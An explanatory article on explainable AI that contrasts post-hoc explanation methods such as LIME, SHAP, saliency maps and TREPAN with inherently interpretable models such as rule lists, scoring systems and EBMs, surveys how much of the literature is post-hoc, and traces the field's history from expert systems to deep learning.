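# Why explainable AI research focuses on post-hoc explanation of black-box models

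## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is the alternative?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of predictive models understandable to people. A model here is a function fitted to data. For example, a bank might use one to calculate an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and payment history. Many modern models combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody, including their builders, can follow how they produce a given output. Researchers can leave such a model as it is and explain its behaviour afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. The alternative is to build an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for people to read its computation. Post-hoc explanation has long been the default for complex neural networks, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic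 Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026).

### The basic terms

A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a critic of post-hoc methods, writes that the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is proprietary. It takes more than 130 inputs and its owner keeps the formula secret, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company released it. Disclosure would help much less with a large neural network, because anyone can download the weights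 of an open one and still have no idea why it gave a particular answer.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. Some of these methods are model-agnostic, meaning they need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model. Others depend on the internals of one type of model, such as a neural network. An explanation can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour overall. Two especially common forms are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in a prediction, and surrogate models, which are simple models fitted to imitate the black box, either everywhere or near one input.

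With an inherently interpretable model (other authors write "intrinsic", "ante-hoc" or "interpretable by design") the work happens during training. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as an optimisation problem: choose the model f that minimises

average error of f + C × interpretability penalty of f

among models that satisfy some interpretability constraint. The penalty might be the number of rules in the model, and the constraint might be that predicted risk never falls as a patient's age rises. The constant C sets how much error the designer will accept for a simpler model. Gao and colleagues offer a practical test for telling the two approaches apart. If the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output, the model is intrinsically interpretable.

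Much of the dispute between the two camps is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator trained to write explanations using human-written ones. Its output will probably be convincing, but its training doesn't tie the words to the computation behind the prediction. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

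Papers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers routinely called models interpretable without any agreed meaning for the word. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Rudin and colleagues keep "explainable" for attempts to explain black boxes, and they object to treating interpretable machine learning as a subset of XAI. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) draws a different distinction, in which interpretability concerns a model's structure and explainability concerns whether its contents map onto known science. One of the best-known models that are interpretable by design has "explainable" in its name. It is safer to go by what a method does, particularly whether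 it explains a finished model or constrains a new one.

### LIME: a small model fitted around one prediction

LIME and SHAP are two post-hoc methods that come up often in this literature. A toy loan model can show how both work. Suppose a lender's model uses two risk factors to make the following predictions.

| High debt | Late payments | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% |
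| yes | no | 20% |
| no | yes | 30% |
| yes | yes | 60% |

An applicant with both risk factors gets a prediction of 60% and wants to know why. (With four rows anyone can read the model directly. A real one might have hundreds of features and no such table.)

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME first represents the input as a row of on/off switches, one for each word in a text, patch of similar pixels in an image, or column in a table. It then makes many copies of the input with random switches off, which means deleting the word, greying out the patch or replacing the table entry with another value. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.

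Next comes the weighting. Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each copy z gets the weight

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally LIME fits a small linear model g to the recorded outputs, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where f is the black box. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

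The loan applicant has four possible copies. If σ halves the weight for each risk factor switched off, the applicant's own row has weight 1, the two rows with one factor have weight ½, and the row with neither has weight ¼. The best linear fit then starts from 1.1 and adds 23.3 points for debt and 33.3 for late payments. The total is 57.8, slightly below the model's 60, because debt and late payments reinforce each other in the model and a linear formula cannot express that. The fit also depends on the choice of σ. If all four rows count equally, the coefficients become 20 and 30 and the fitted prediction drops to 55.

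The original LIME paper illustrates the method's use with a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right. But LIME's output for one post put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, and a person could see this without knowing how the classifier worked inside. LIME was reasonably fast by 2016 standards, taking under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

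### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is already playing. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction and a base value.

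To compute it for the loan applicant, start at 10% and add the risk factors one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| debt first, then late payments | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| late payments first, then debt | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

So debt accounts for 20 points and late payments for 30, and together they make up the whole rise of 50 points from 10% to 60%. In general, with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

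φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are ½, which gives the plain averages above.

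The rule is appealing because Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that satisfy the three properties Lundberg and Lee require. The attributions plus the base value must add up to the prediction. An absent feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not go down. LIME is also additive, but its weights are a matter of judgement, and in general it breaks at least one of these conditions, as the fitted 57.8 did above.

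The 20 points for debt are an average over orderings, so they don't measure what paying off the debt would achieve for this applicant. Without the debt, the prediction falls by 30 points, from 60% to 30%.

The loan example compares the applicant with someone who has neither risk factor. With real models, SHAP normally treats an absent feature as unknown and averages the model's predictions over the values it might take, so the base value is the average prediction. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, 30 features give more than a billion, so software estimates the Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but changes the weights so that the solution is the Shapley values.

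### Other explanations of finished models

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter most for the class a network assigned to it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed such maps from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel changes the score for a class.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. If the lender rejects anyone whose risk is above 25%, the applicant could learn that without the late payments, their risk would have been 20% and the loan would have been approved. Counterfactual explanations are attractive because they don't require examining the model's inner workings, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) emphasize in the title of their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

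Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal parts to find out how they produce its behaviour. For example, they might alter one component and watch the output, or train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first one's internal activity into a small number of recognisable features.

Gao and colleagues group this last kind of work with LIME, even though LIME never looks inside the model, because in both cases the researcher starts from a fixed, trained model and applies external tools to it. The same is true of saliency maps and counterfactuals. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model.

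### Models that people can read

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. Several kinds of such models are well established for tabular data (rows and columns with meaningful features, such as loan or patient records).

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin prints one in full, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, to predict arrest within two years of release:

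1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The algorithm chose these rules from data, though they look like a rule of thumb. It minimises the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it includes another rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

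A scoring system assigns a few whole-number points and adds them up. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A patient whose total is above 1 screens positive. A woman of 62 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and should go for a test. Without hypertension, she would score 0 and screen negative. A doctor can do this sum in their head and see which fact changed the result.

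Medicine used such scores long before machine learning. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk. A panel of experts chose its points, and the totals convert to risks from 1.9% (no points) to 18.2% (six points). In Ustun and Rudin's method, a computer chooses both the features and the points.

Points are a crude way to handle a quantity like age, where the real effect may climb slowly and then steeply. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

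f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here f₀ is a constant, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and fᵢ is the curve that turns this value into a contribution. When the output is a probability, a fixed function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Each curve depends on only one feature, so the whole model fits on a page of plots. Rudin and colleagues show such a page for a diabetes model, with one panel giving the contribution of a patient's blood glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test.

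The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern way of fitting a GAM, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as part of *InterpretML*, a software package from Microsoft. Boosting builds a model out of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. Ordinary boosted trees mix features freely, and the result is a black box. An EBM lets each tree use one feature, and cycles through the features in very small steps so that their order makes no difference. The trees for a feature then add up to its curve. An EBM can also detect pairs of features that act together, and add a term for each such pair:

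f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The reader can view a two-feature term as a heat map. According to InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine*, training takes longer than for comparable methods, but prediction is fast because it needs only table lookups and a sum.

In percentage points, the loan model's prediction starts at 10 and adds 10 for debt, 20 for late payments, and another 20 if both are present. A GAM with only single-feature curves cannot reproduce that last two-feature term, while a model with the pair term shows it separately. The Shapley calculation splits those 20 points equally between the two features, which raises debt from 10 to 20 and late payments from 20 to 30. Someone who sees only the two attributions cannot tell that the features interact.

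### A matter of degree

A model in one of these forms is readable only if it is small enough, so the definition of an interpretable model has to include size. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about linear models that give weight to hundreds of features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of interpretable models, therefore caps the depth of its decision trees.

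 The purpose of the cap is to keep each tree small enough for a person to work through by hand.

Lipton distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work out a prediction in reasonable time, as with the three-rule list and the sleep apnea score. It is decomposable if each part has a meaning of its own. An EBM with forty curves and a dozen heat maps is decomposable, though few people could hold all of it in mind. Decomposability also depends on the features, since a curve for an anonymous or heavily engineered variable means little. Even a plain weight can mislead. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or weak immunity.

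Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables work together to models with a single light constraint, such as that predicted risk must never fall as age increases. Neural networks can fall between these extremes. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its output from them, so a person can follow the second step but usually not the first.

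Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. They cite attention, a component of language models. Many researchers had read attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold models called inherently interpretable to the same tests of faithfulness as any post-hoc method.

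## How much of the research is post-hoc?

Surveys of explainable AI tend to describe post-hoc explanation as the larger part of the field or, like Gao and colleagues, as the default. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) says that most techniques are post-hoc but gives no count. The journal editorial *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2024) describes XAI as a new research area with a strong focus on applying post-hoc methods to black boxes.

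A few teams have counted how much of the explainable AI literature is post-hoc, and their figures range from about 15% to about 62%. The figure depends on where the papers appeared, whether they propose a method or use one, and what each team classified as interpretable.

The definition of XAI can determine how much of the research counts as post-hoc. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) uses "XAI" to mean post-hoc explanation and treats interpretable models as separate, so all XAI is post-hoc by definition. Measuring the post-hoc share makes sense only if the field includes both approaches, as it does in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which treats "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning" as synonyms.

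### Papers that propose new methods

The review by Nauta and colleagues covers twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020, including the main ones for machine learning, computer vision and language processing. They searched paper titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" and got 606 hits. Screening left 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 of those introduced a new method.

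Nauta and colleagues sorted the 312 papers into three types, and a paper could belong to more than one. The types are post-hoc methods, built-in interpretability, and training a model to output explanations that match examples supplied with the data. Most of the papers fall into the first two types, and only a small minority into the third. The review doesn't identify either of the first two as more common.

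That split doesn't show a field devoted almost entirely to post-hoc work, but its "built-in" category is very broad. It includes scoring sheets and other models that a person can read from start to finish, but also neural networks with an attention mechanism, networks trained with a penalty that encourages sparsity, and networks with an extra component that produces an explanation alongside the prediction. Most such networks are still black boxes. Three-quarters of the 312 papers were about explaining neural networks, and another 17% dealt with "other" models, usually ones the researchers had designed for a particular prediction task. So rule lists, scoring systems and GAMs probably made up a much smaller part of this literature than the two-way split suggests.

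Model-agnostic methods such as LIME were a minority too, at 15% of the papers.

Moshkovitz and colleagues give more recent figures, and theirs is the only one of these reviews that directly assesses whether each conference paper is mainly post-hoc. They searched the abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences, for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. They give the period as 2023–2024, although their results run to ICLR 2025. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were primarily about explaining machine-learning models. The model answered twenty yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers that remained.

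According to those answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method. The most common topic was concept-based explanation (31%), a category that includes sparse autoencoders, followed by mechanistic interpretability (19%) and feature attribution and saliency maps (18%). One question asked whether the paper claims to be primarily about post-hoc explanation of black-box models, and another asked whether it claims to be primarily about models that are interpretable by construction. Moshkovitz and colleagues later asked the same questions about papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing.

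| Conference | Primarily post-hoc | Primarily interpretable by construction |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 25% | 48% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 17% | 50% |
| ICML 2023 | 27% | 56% |
| ICML 2024 | 26% | 47% |
| ICLR 2024 | 29% | 50% |
| ICLR 2025 | 28% | 49% |
| CVPR 2025 | 15% | 38% |
| ACL 2025 | 31% | 30% |

Papers on interpretable models outnumber post-hoc papers by about two to one at the three machine-learning conferences. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the usual claim that research focuses on post-hoc explanation. The two are roughly level only at ACL.

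The 17% post-hoc share for NeurIPS 2024 is too low by Moshkovitz and colleagues' own definition. They list mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution as post-hoc techniques, and these were the primary topics of 23% and 11% of the papers. Gemini must have answered "no" to the post-hoc question for many papers that fit the definition, probably because the question was about what a paper claims. Someone who studies the circuits inside a language model rarely describes the work as "post-hoc explanation of a black box", and may well call it "interpretability".

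The check on Gemini's accuracy was also light. The researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and their answers matched the model's on 22 (88%). With so few checks, barely one per question, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Nearly all the other NeurIPS 2023 figures fit a set of 114 papers, while the two in the table fit a set of 151, so these two central shares seem to come from a larger pool than the 617.

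The topic figures allow a rough correction. Mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution together make up about 37% of the literature, if few papers count as both. Some concept-based papers, such as those on sparse autoencoders, are also post-hoc, though others, such as those on concept bottleneck models, are not. Allowing for overlap between the topics, the post-hoc share at these conferences is probably between 40% and 60%, which is well above a quarter and fits the earlier finding of two large camps.

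The mix of topics in post-hoc research has been changing. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation in the 2014–2020 papers. At ICLR 2025, 30% of the explainability papers were about mechanistic interpretability and 15% were about feature attribution or saliency. Counting only papers on LIME, SHAP and similar methods would now miss much of the post-hoc research at these conferences.

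### Papers that use explanations

The evidence for a post-hoc majority is much stronger in applied research than in conference papers that propose methods. Researchers who want to predict sepsis or the properties of an alloy usually use an existing method, while those proposing one for a conference have a reason to try something new.

The most careful count comes from medicine. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) searched five databases in May 2024 and found 13,860 records. They kept only peer-reviewed studies in which people, mostly clinicians, assessed computer-generated explanations of a real AI model's output. Of the 82 studies that remained, 80 were from 2019 or later.

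Under an existing taxonomy of explanation methods, 51 studies (62%) used post-hoc methods, 23 (28%) used the model itself as the explanation, and 20 (24%) used methods that explain the underlying data. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies combined methods. Seven studies used both a post-hoc method and the model itself. Without them, the ratio of post-hoc to model-based studies is higher, at 44 to 16.

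The model-based category is broad, including neural networks with adjusted architectures and systems that produce a prediction and an explanation together. Only 12 of the 82 studies used a model that the taxonomy classes as inherently interpretable. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies according to the review's text and 23 according to its table.

Post-hoc methods were more common in the review's studies of tabular data than in its other studies, even though neural networks are hard to replace in medical imaging. The review lists every study by data type and by method, and matching the two lists shows that 26 of the 35 tabular studies used a post-hoc method (74%), compared with 25 of the other 47 (53%). Only five of the tabular studies used an inherently interpretable model, and two of those added a post-hoc method as well. The numbers are small, but they show frequent use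 of post-hoc methods on patient records, a kind of data for which scoring systems and GAMs are well established.

The lists also show that post-hoc studies and black-box studies need to be counted separately. In four studies, researchers applied a post-hoc method even though the only model was one that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues class as linear.

In the natural and social sciences, some researchers train a model on their data, explain it, and treat the explanation as a hypothesis about the world. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) examined which explanation methods these researchers use. They found 1,151 articles in the Scopus database, used language models to screen the abstracts, and read the remaining 111 articles themselves. Of these, 56 used explainable AI in this way, and 39 of the 56 (70%) used SHAP.

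That 70% probably overstates SHAP's share, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms, alongside "explainable artificial intelligence" and "interpretable machine learning". An article could get into the sample because its abstract mentioned SHAP, while an article using LIME or a decision tree had to contain one of the two general phrases. Rawal and colleagues say that they did not attempt a thorough review, and they were arguing for a new method that competes with SHAP. Their figure is reasonable evidence that SHAP is common in this kind of science, but it cannot show how SHAP compares with interpretable models, because the search favoured articles that mention SHAP.

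### When "explainable" means a black box plus SHAP

Post-hoc research is hard to count partly because researchers use the word "explainable" for models that nobody can read. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, noticed that some application papers train a model, run a SHAP or LIME library on it, and call the result an explainable model. They wanted to find out how many such papers checked whether the explanations were any good.

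A Scopus search targeted papers from 2016 to 2022 that described an AI application, used a word such as "explainable" or "interpretability", and referred to SHAP or LIME. It returned 487 papers, of which 286 were freely accessible. Mainali read the 281 that she could download and kept 187. The rejected papers included 34 that discussed explainability but used no explanation method.

Of the 187 papers, 152 (81%) did not evaluate their explanations, even though a case study or any quantitative test would have counted. Evaluation was missing from 92 of the 102 papers that simply used the SHAP library, and from 33 of the 49 that proposed a new explanation method. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the method papers at computer science conferences offered only hand-picked examples as evaluation. The two reviews used different standards, but methods seem to get most of their testing when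 their inventors publish them, and little when others apply them to new problems.

Every paper in the sample had to refer to SHAP or LIME, so the 81% doesn't show how research divides between post-hoc explanation and interpretable models. It does matter to anyone measuring that division, because many authors call a model explainable, or even interpretable, when they have added a feature attribution to it. A reviewer who sorts papers by their titles or the claims in their abstracts will count some of these as work on interpretable models.

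Citation counts also suggest that SHAP and LIME have spread widely. In May 2023, Mainali and Weber found about 12,700 Google Scholar citations for the SHAP paper and 12,500 for the LIME paper, compared with about 2,200 for a well-known post-hoc method that traces predictions back to training examples. In 2026, Rawal and colleagues put the combined total for SHAP and LIME above 100,000, roughly four times the 2023 total. Citations are a loose measure of use, since critics of SHAP cite it too.

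### What the searches miss

All of these counts begin with a keyword search, and the keywords fit some kinds of research better than others. *Optimized Risk Scores*, by Ustun and Rudin, presents their method for building risk scores. It appeared in 2017 at KDD, a data-mining conference, and the review by Nauta and colleagues covers both that conference and that year. They cite the paper as an example of an interpretable model, but their search could not have found it because its title contains none of their search words. They also did not search for "intelligibility", which they mention as another name for the same idea.

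The search would also have missed some post-hoc papers because of their titles. One example is *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (ICML 2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, a popular feature attribution method for neural networks. Searching abstracts, as Moshkovitz and colleagues did, should reduce the problem for both kinds of research.

The choice of venues probably biases the results more. Both conference reviews leave out statistics journals, where much of the work on additive models appears, and medical journals, where doctors publish and test risk scores. The healthcare review did search a medical database, but its search terms covered explanation, interpretability and AI systems. The reviewers also excluded 39 studies for not evaluating the explanation. A study of a scoring sheet could easily fail that criterion because the sheet has no separate explanation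 to evaluate.

The post-hoc share depends on what counts as research on interpretable models. Most medical papers that use logistic regression shouldn't count, because they use a simple model out of habit and don't study how to make models readable. If all of them were included, post-hoc explanation would be a small minority. Work like Ustun and Rudin's does belong in the count, since it aims to produce models that people can use by hand. Including all research of that kind would lower the post-hoc share, but nobody has measured by how much.

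### Which preference the counts support

The common claim that most XAI is post-hoc is well supported for people who apply existing methods, and the healthcare figures suggest that it is true even where an interpretable model would have been a realistic option. The claim is weaker for researchers who invent methods. Perhaps half of the work at the machine-learning conferences is post-hoc, and many papers at least claim to build interpretability into the model.

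Fully readable models are scarce in both groups. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers across the three machine-learning conferences were primarily about models other than neural networks. The share was 29% at ICML 2023, 8% at ICLR 2024 and 9% at ICLR 2025. These percentages include rule lists, scoring systems, decision trees and GAMs, but also random forests and other black boxes that aren't neural networks. Most of the conference papers that present an alternative to post-hoc explanation must therefore also be about neural networks, with some part of the network made easier to read. The counts show that researchers strongly prefer to study neural networks and more moderately prefer to explain them after training.

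## How did explaining black boxes become the field's main task?

Researchers worked on explanation in AI decades before deep learning, at first on programs whose reasoning people could read. The focus on black boxes came later, as less readable models began to predict better.

### Expert systems had rules to report

Many early AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that specialists had supplied. MYCIN, a well-known example from the 1970s, helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. A simplified example of its rules is that a Gram-negative, rod-shaped bacterium that grows without oxygen is probably *Bacteroides*. MYCIN started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, and checked their conditions against the facts of the case. A doctor could also type a question in English, which the program answered from the same rules and facts, according to *Explainable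 Artificial Intelligence: a Systematic Review* (2020).

That review classifies MYCIN's explanations as post-hoc, but *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) calls expert systems inherently explainable. The second label fits better here because MYCIN's explanations showed the rules that had produced its advice.

Doctors tended to ignore an expert system's advice if it came without a rationale, as *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts, so developers had a practical reason to add explanations. But a list of the rules the system had applied often didn't satisfy users. Some researchers therefore separated explaining from problem-solving, even though the rules were readable. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes one such system, REX, which used one knowledge-based component to solve the problem and another to explain the solution.

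Expert systems lost ground for other reasons. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wrote in its 2016 call for explainable AI proposals that these systems were expensive to build and coped badly with real-world complexity. Machine learning replaced the experts' rules with models fitted to data, many of which contained no rules that could be reported.

### Rule extraction: a tree that imitates a network

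In the 1990s, researchers tried to extract rules from trained neural networks. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) divides these rule-extraction methods into those that translate a network's internal connections into rules, those that learn rules only from its outputs, and those that combine the two.

TREPAN learns only from the answers. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a paper from the middle of that decade, describe how it builds a decision tree that imitates a network:

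1. Run the training examples through the network and label each one with the network's answer.
2. Find the branch where extending the tree would do most to improve its agreement with the network.
3. Gather at least 1,000 examples for that branch. If too few training examples reach it, invent more that satisfy the branch's conditions and have the network label them.
4. Split the branch by the test that best separates the network's answers. A test can take a form such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
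5. Stop extending a branch once nearly all the network's answers there agree, and stop altogether at 15 splits.

Step 2 uses the score

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A branch with 40% of cases and 90% agreement scores 0.04. One with 10% of cases and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first.

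An ordinary decision-tree algorithm has fewer training examples to work with as it moves down the tree, so it often chooses the lower splits badly. TREPAN avoids this problem because the invented examples in step 3 give it as much labelled data as it needs.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four datasets. C4.5, in the table below, was a standard algorithm for learning a tree directly from data.

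| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from neural networks because the networks were more accurate. The networks had the highest accuracy on every task, and Craven and Shavlik wrote that networks often predict better than readable models in areas where people need to understand the result. They also pointed out that their method, TREPAN, uses the network only as a black box and could be applied to other opaque models. Both the accuracy argument for post-hoc explanation and the idea of a model-agnostic method were therefore in print about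 twenty years before LIME.

On the heart disease data, TREPAN's tree had about 12 splits, fewer than C4.5's, and was almost 11 points more accurate, though the exact gap is uncertain because the dataset has only 303 patients. A good readable tree existed, and the standard algorithm had failed to find it. A hospital could have used TREPAN's tree to make predictions instead of the network and lost less than three points of accuracy. Craven and Shavlik did report that their trees beat the ordinary ones, but they had set out to describe the network.

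### Breiman: accuracy first, understanding afterwards

The statistician Leo Breiman made the accuracy argument much more general. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two groups. Data modellers assume that a process of a certain form, such as a linear equation, generated the data. They estimate its coefficients and interpret them as information about nature. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group and wanted more of them to join the second. He argued that if a model fits nature badly, conclusions drawn from its coefficients may be wrong, even if the coefficients are easy to interpret.

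Breiman valued readable models. He once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree about delays in criminal trials, and one of them immediately recognised a slow district in it. But he thought that making a model readable made it less accurate, a conflict he called the Occam dilemma. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

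His evidence included a comparison of the forest and the single tree on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on all of them. The error rate for recognising letters was 3.4% for the forest and 12.4% for the single tree. For diagnosing breast cancer, the rates were 2.9% and 5.9%. The difference was small for diabetes, at 24.2% and 25.3%.

Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He illustrated it with records of 155 hepatitis patients. A logistic regression, the usual readable model in medicine, got 17.4% of cases wrong. Two variables appeared most important from its coefficients, but a regression using only those two got 22.9% wrong. Breiman preferred to train a random forest, which is a black box, and explain it post hoc by measuring how much its error rose when a variable's values were scrambled. *Interpretable Machine Learning – A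 Brief History, State-of-the-Art and Challenges* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) counts this importance measure among the field's milestones.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one Breiman drew. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) objects that Breiman's single trees all came from CART, an algorithm he helped create in 1984. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb rather than searching for the best tree overall, which would have been impractical on the computers of the time. Its errors therefore don't show how accurate a readable tree can be, and TREPAN's heart disease tree is an early example of the difference between CART's accuracy and what a readable tree can achieve. Rudin also argues that neither culture was trying to build models that were both readable and optimised for prediction, because the data modellers paid little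 attention to predictive accuracy and the algorithmic modellers paid little to readability.

Breiman clearly recommended the approach that post-hoc research later took, but it is harder to establish how far he was responsible for its adoption. DARPA made the same claim about accuracy in 2016 without citing him, and Craven and Shavlik had made a similar one before him.

### Deep learning and the rise of LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP

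In 2012 a deep neural network with about 60 million adjustable weights won the ImageNet photo-labeling contest by a wide margin. Its inputs were pixels, and a single pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody could replace the network with a short list of rules about its inputs. GAMs had no ready equivalent for photographs either. Anyone who wanted to explain one of the new image classifiers therefore had to start with a trained network.

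Interpretability research took off around 2015, a few years after the ImageNet result, according to Molnar and colleagues, who looked at Google searches and published papers. This timing is consistent with the idea that deep learning created the demand, but doesn't prove it. Rudin suggests a reason why machine-learning researchers in particular might have come to expect complex models to perform best. Many of them worked on computer vision, where the correct label isn't random (a picture of a chair always shows a chair) and a more powerful model can keep improving. Equipment failures and crime are partly random, and she found that complicated methods did little to improve predictions of them.

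The three methods that became most familiar, including LIME and SHAP, all work on models that already exist. Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME in February 2016 as a way to explain any classifier, and argued that people need explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction or deploy a model. SHAP followed in 2017 and also worked with any model.

Grad-CAM, which appeared between them, is for image networks. It takes a late layer that still records where things are in the picture and uses gradients to measure how strongly each of the layer's feature maps affects the score for a class such as "dog". It then weights the maps accordingly and adds them up to produce a heat map of the regions that raised the score. An earlier method, CAM, produced similar heat maps but required a particular arrangement of the final layers, so many networks had to be modified and retrained before CAM could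 be used, which Grad-CAM made unnecessary.

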